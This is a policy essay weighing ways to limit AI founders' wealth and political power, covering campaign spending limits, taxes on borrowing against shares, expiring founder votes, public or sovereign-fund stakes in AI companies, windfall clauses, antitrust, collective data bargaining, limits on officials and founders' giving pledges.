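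The US Supreme Court is the main obstacle to limiting political spending. It ruled in 1976 that the government can't limit what people spend on their own political speech, and it extended this to corporations in 2010. A constitutional amendment could override these rulings, but it would need two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and the approval of 38 states, so one is unlikely soon. New York City avoids the problem by matching small donations with public money instead of limiting spending. In citywide races, the city pays eight dollars for each of the first $250 a resident donates, so a $250 gift is worth $2,250 to a candidate.

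A cap would also give some rich people an advantage over others. Musk owns a social network and could promote a candidate without donating anything, while an AI founder who owns no media would lose their main means of political influence. Still, $5,000 limits would remove a lot of money. Matching funds help candidates but do nothing about ballot measures like the ones in California.

### Taxes on paper wealth

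A federal wealth tax faces a legal problem as well as a political one. The Constitution requires Congress to divide "direct" taxes among the states by population, and the Supreme Court has not settled whether a wealth tax is a direct tax. In 2024 the Court declined to decide whether Congress can tax gains on assets the owner has not sold.

The law professors Edward Fox and Zachary Liscow propose taxing owners when they borrow against their shares, as if they had sold shares worth the amount of the loan. An Anthropic founder who borrowed $1 billion would owe about $200 million at the 20 percent federal rate. A loan puts cash in the owner's hands, so the tax should be easier to defend in court. Some Democrats in Congress support the idea, but it is not law. The strongest objection is that rich Americans borrow little compared with the gains on shares they haven't sold, as Fox and Liscow's own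 research shows. Owners can also avoid the tax by borrowing less. Taxing gains at death would reach many that this tax misses, since current law lets heirs inherit shares without anyone ever paying income tax on the increase in value.

Krugman, in *Will our Hyper-Gilded Age Usher in Genuine Populism?*, thinks voters are ready for politicians who stand up to the very rich. California's results suggest they are less ready than he hopes, though the state's governor was on the other side. Taxes also do little to limit founders' control of their companies. Anthropic's founders, for example, could sell most of their stock to pay a tax and still keep their special share.

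### Expiry dates for founders' votes

In 2018, the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, asked the two main American stock exchanges to require that extra votes expire within seven years of a listing unless other shareholders extend them. Neither exchange adopted the rule. An exchange that adopted it alone would risk losing listings to the other, so the Securities and Exchange Commission or Congress would probably have to impose it on both.

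Under a seven-year limit, Zuckerberg's extra votes would have expired in 2019. The Anthropic founders' share would last until November 2033.

Founders object that they would stay private to avoid the rule, or that short-sighted investors would take over. The threat to stay private is weaker for AI companies than for most, because few private investors can supply the sums they need. The risk of a takeover is more serious, but a trust that elects most of the board reduces it, so there is a case for exempting companies whose trust is truly independent.

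### A public stake in AI companies

Politicians who agree on little else like the idea of giving the public shares in AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that Trump mentioned government stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in June 2026, and describes Anthropic as not taking part in the plan. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that OpenAI had talked with White House officials for over a year about donating between 1 and 5 percent of its shares. At OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation target, 5 percent would be worth about $180 for each American.

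Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, has proposed a bill that would tax AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The companies would make a one-time payment of half their stock to a sovereign wealth fund, which would never sell it. Each year the government could spend 5 percent of the fund's value on dividends and public services. Sanders expects the dividends to start at about $1,000 a person.

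Anthropic's revenue is still too small to fund the payments Sanders proposes. Half of the company at its listing valuation would be worth $750 billion, and 5 percent of that is $37.5 billion a year. Sanders says the money would come from company dividends. Other shareholders would be entitled to the same dividend on their half, so Anthropic would have to pay out $75 billion a year, or about 1.7 times its annualised revenue. The fund would pay Americans well only if AI became far more profitable, which is also when they would most need the money if AI had taken their jobs.

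In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) objects that the government would control the companies and also have a reason never to let them fail. Sanders's bill bans using the fund for bailouts, but a later Congress could repeal the ban. In *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, Abdullahi (2026) worries that the government would regulate companies whose shares it owned. Supporters could answer this by proposing that the fund hold non-voting shares and have independent managers. Sanders would not accept that, because he wants the public to be able to vote against AI projects that would harm it.

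In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) argues that technology companies differ too much from the industries behind the Norwegian and Alaskan funds for the comparison to hold. This is partly right, because Norway and Alaska owned the oil in the ground, and Norway's fund spreads its risk by investing in thousands of companies abroad. A better comparison is Sweden, where unions proposed in 1976 that companies hand over a fifth of their profits each year as new shares to funds run by workers. Business owners marched against the plan. Parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983, and the next conservative government abolished it within a decade, so a public stake that depends on one party's majority may not survive a change of government.

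As of June, there was no legal mechanism for the public to take stakes in AI companies, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's offer to donate 5% of its shares to a US sovereign wealth fund would probably also need approval from Congress, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *OpenAI запропонувала пожертвувати 5% своїх акцій суверенному фонду добробуту США* (Сизов, 2026). The same report says one aim of the offer is good relations with the administration, so the donation could give OpenAI political influence as well as share its wealth.

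### Promising future profits

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a windfall clause, a binding promise by AI companies to give away part of any extremely large profits. It would not require government ownership. For example, a company might promise 20 percent of its profits above 1 percent of world output. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so the company would owe nothing until its profits passed $1.2 trillion a year. Signing therefore costs a company almost nothing today, while investors still think such profits unlikely.

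No leading AI company is known to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI once had a similar commitment, a cap that limited its first investors to 100 times their money and left the rest to its non-profit. It removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring, when profits above the cap had begun to look plausible and new investors wanted a share of them. O'Keefe and his colleagues would reply that a proper clause is a contract that outsiders can enforce. But the company and those outsiders could still agree to change it, so whether the clause lasts depends largely on who the outsiders are.

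### Antitrust and open access

Antitrust law could stop AI companies from merging, or stop chip and cloud companies from using their investments in AI developers to shut out rivals. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission published a study of such partnerships, including Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, but did not bring a case alongside it. In September 2025 a judge ordered Google to share some search data with competitors but refused to make it sell its browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search.

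Cohen thinks technology oligarchs have made themselves largely immune to the usual tools of economic regulation. That seems too strong, since courts still hear antitrust cases against their companies and sometimes rule against them. A better objection to antitrust is that frontier AI companies already compete hard, so there may be no monopoly to break up. Even if there were one, Rockefeller's experience suggests that its founder would keep the money after a breakup.

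Open access is meant to give people outside the leading companies the means to compete. California passed a law in 2025 to plan a public computing cluster, and any developer can publish its model's weights. But a public cluster would have to be very large to matter next to Anthropic's $900 billion of commitments, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) adds that open models won't spread power if closed models stay ahead, or if profiting from open models takes a lot of capital.

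### Bargaining over data

Vincent and his colleagues would rather give more power to the people whose work trains the models. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and whoever can collect and process the most information gets most of the value. A writer who refuses to let a company use her articles changes nothing, because the company can use somebody else's.

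A group can negotiate better terms than its members can separately. Suppose an AI company would lose $100,000 a year if one of a thousand newspapers withdrew its articles, but $2 billion if all of them did. If the newspapers negotiated separately, they could get at most $100 million a year in total. Together they could ask for up to $2 billion, and could also demand limits on how the company uses their work.

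Agreeing on a price together can look like an illegal cartel, so Vincent and his colleagues want governments to exempt such agreements from antitrust law. They also want researchers to find better ways to measure how much a piece of data contributes to a model. The United States has no general exemption yet, though authors have already bargained collectively through the courts. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million works. The total is about 0.1 percent of the company's value at its listing.

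The main weakness of this proposal is that AI companies may need less of this data as their models learn more from practice tasks. Vincent and his colleagues expect models to keep needing new human work, which is probably true for news and research but less clear for novels. High fees could also keep out start-ups that can't pay them.

### Limits on officials

Most of these proposals restrain owners, but conflict-of-interest rules restrain the officials they deal with. Federal law bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, but it exempts the president and vice-president and allows waivers such as the one Sacks had. Congress could extend the rule to the president, ban his family from doing business with foreign governments and their funds, and require the publication of every deal that links a licence to a payment. Democrats proposed several bills in 2025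 to stop presidents from profiting from cryptocurrency, but none passed that year.

Enforcement is the obvious problem, because the Justice Department answers to the president. The ban on fees for export licences has not stopped the tariff on Nvidia's chips, because the company that pays it would rather have the licences than challenge the tariff. Congress could let competitors or state governments sue instead. Courts might not accept all of these plaintiffs, but it would be harder for a president and a company to ignore the law together.

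### When a restraint becomes a weapon

A president can use almost any power over founders to punish his opponents. White House recordings from 1971 show Richard Nixon discussing how the threat of antitrust suits could make television networks treat him better. Putin's government used a tax bill to take most of Yukos.

| Tool | How a president could misuse it | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limits | Prosecute only the other party's donors | A commission that neither party controls |
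| Taxes | Order audits of critics | The existing ban on White House requests for audits |
| Expiry of founder votes | Put pressure on a board the founder no longer controls | An independent trust that elects most directors |
| Public stake | Vote out directors who oppose him | Non-voting shares and managers with long terms |
| Antitrust | Start or drop a case as a reward or punishment | Proof in court, and the states' right to bring their own cases |
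| Data bargaining | Grant exemptions only to friendly publishers | One exemption in law for everyone |

Sanders's fund is the riskiest of these. The president would appoint its seven directors, with the Senate's approval, and they would vote half the stock of every large AI company. The Pentagon failed to make Anthropic drop its two prohibitions, but a government that could replace the company's directors would not need to threaten it. Anthropic's share structure would partly protect it, an unexpected advantage of founder control, unless the law overrode that structure.

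Hungary may soon show whether reformers can avoid this trap. Voters removed Viktor Orbán in April 2026 after sixteen years in which public contracts and regulatory pressure had enriched his allies. His successor, Péter Magyar, won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament and has promised an office to recover assets. The office could return stolen money, but it could also be used to ruin the previous government's supporters.

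Fixed rules are safer than case-by-case decisions. A tax that takes the same percentage from everyone above $1 billion gives officials less leverage over any one founder than a merger review does. This is an argument for taxes, expiry dates and general limits on officials, and against public voting shares.

### What the founders have promised

Carnegie gave away most of his fortune, and Krugman complains that Musk and the investor Peter Thiel have given away almost none of theirs. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of theirs. The pledge was worth $112 billion at the listing price (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*) and about $160 billion at the price of 3 December. Dario Amodei has warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (quoted in Sataua 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving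 pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). But Sataua also reports that the company describes the pledges in its filing as voluntary and revocable, with no fixed dates or recipients. It is too early to say whether the founders will keep them, since they have hardly been able to sell shares yet.

Keeping the pledge would greatly reduce their wealth, but not necessarily their influence. A donor who puts shares into a private foundation can chair it and decide who gets the money. The foundation has to pay out only about 5 percent of its assets a year. A donor-advised fund, an account at a charity whose holder recommends the grants, has no legal minimum. Neither can pay for election campaigns, but some other non-profits can. In 2021 the manufacturer Barre Seid gave his $1.6 billion company to one run by a conservative activist. A founder who donated 80 percent of their stake, or $22.8 billion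 of stock, would also avoid the roughly $4.6 billion in capital gains tax due on a sale.

Henry Ford and his son Edsel left most of their car company to the Ford Foundation as non-voting stock, so the family avoided a huge estate tax and kept control of the company. Today the family has 40 percent of the votes with about 2 percent of the shares. This ratio of votes to shares, or control wedge, is about 20, close to what Anthropic's founders would have after giving away 80 percent. The family did lose control of the foundation. Henry Ford II resigned from its board in 1976, complaining that its work ignored the capitalism that had funded it.

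Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is less independent than that. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced that the company would commit 5 percent of its shares, now worth about $100 billion, to a wholly owned subsidiary. The money could go to non-profits or directly to groups such as workers who lose their jobs. Anthropic promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) found that the October share filing omits this promise, and that Anthropic's board decides where the money goes until it approves a separate structure.

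The board may add up to 2 percent of the company each time the share price rises by half, starting from the listing price. The first threshold is $124.50, not far above the December record, but the price has to be above it on at least 90 of 120 trading days. These additions could make the fund enormous without reducing the founders' votes, and charities hoping for a grant might hesitate to criticise Anthropic. An outside board with a fixed right to the money would limit the company's power much better.

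The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, a legal power that Anthropic's fund lacks. If it still owns 26 percent of the company, its stake would be worth about $325 billion at OpenAI's target valuation. But nearly the same people have run the foundation and the company, and because almost all the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI, it loses billions whenever it slows the company down.

Fortune cites Ben & Jerry's as a warning. The ice cream maker had an independent board to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it. Unilever removed Ben & Jerry's chief executive after a political dispute, co-founder Jerry Greenfield quit, and Unilever then spun off its whole ice cream business. The board had contractual rights but did not own the company. OpenAI's foundation is in a stronger position, although its directors would have to choose to use it.

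The Associated Press reports that the White House accord leaves open the possibility that its voluntary steps will later become law. Amodei has suggested paying for income support with taxes on AI companies or higher taxes on capital gains. Anthropic's founders could give up control without waiting for Congress by leaving the company that holds their special share.
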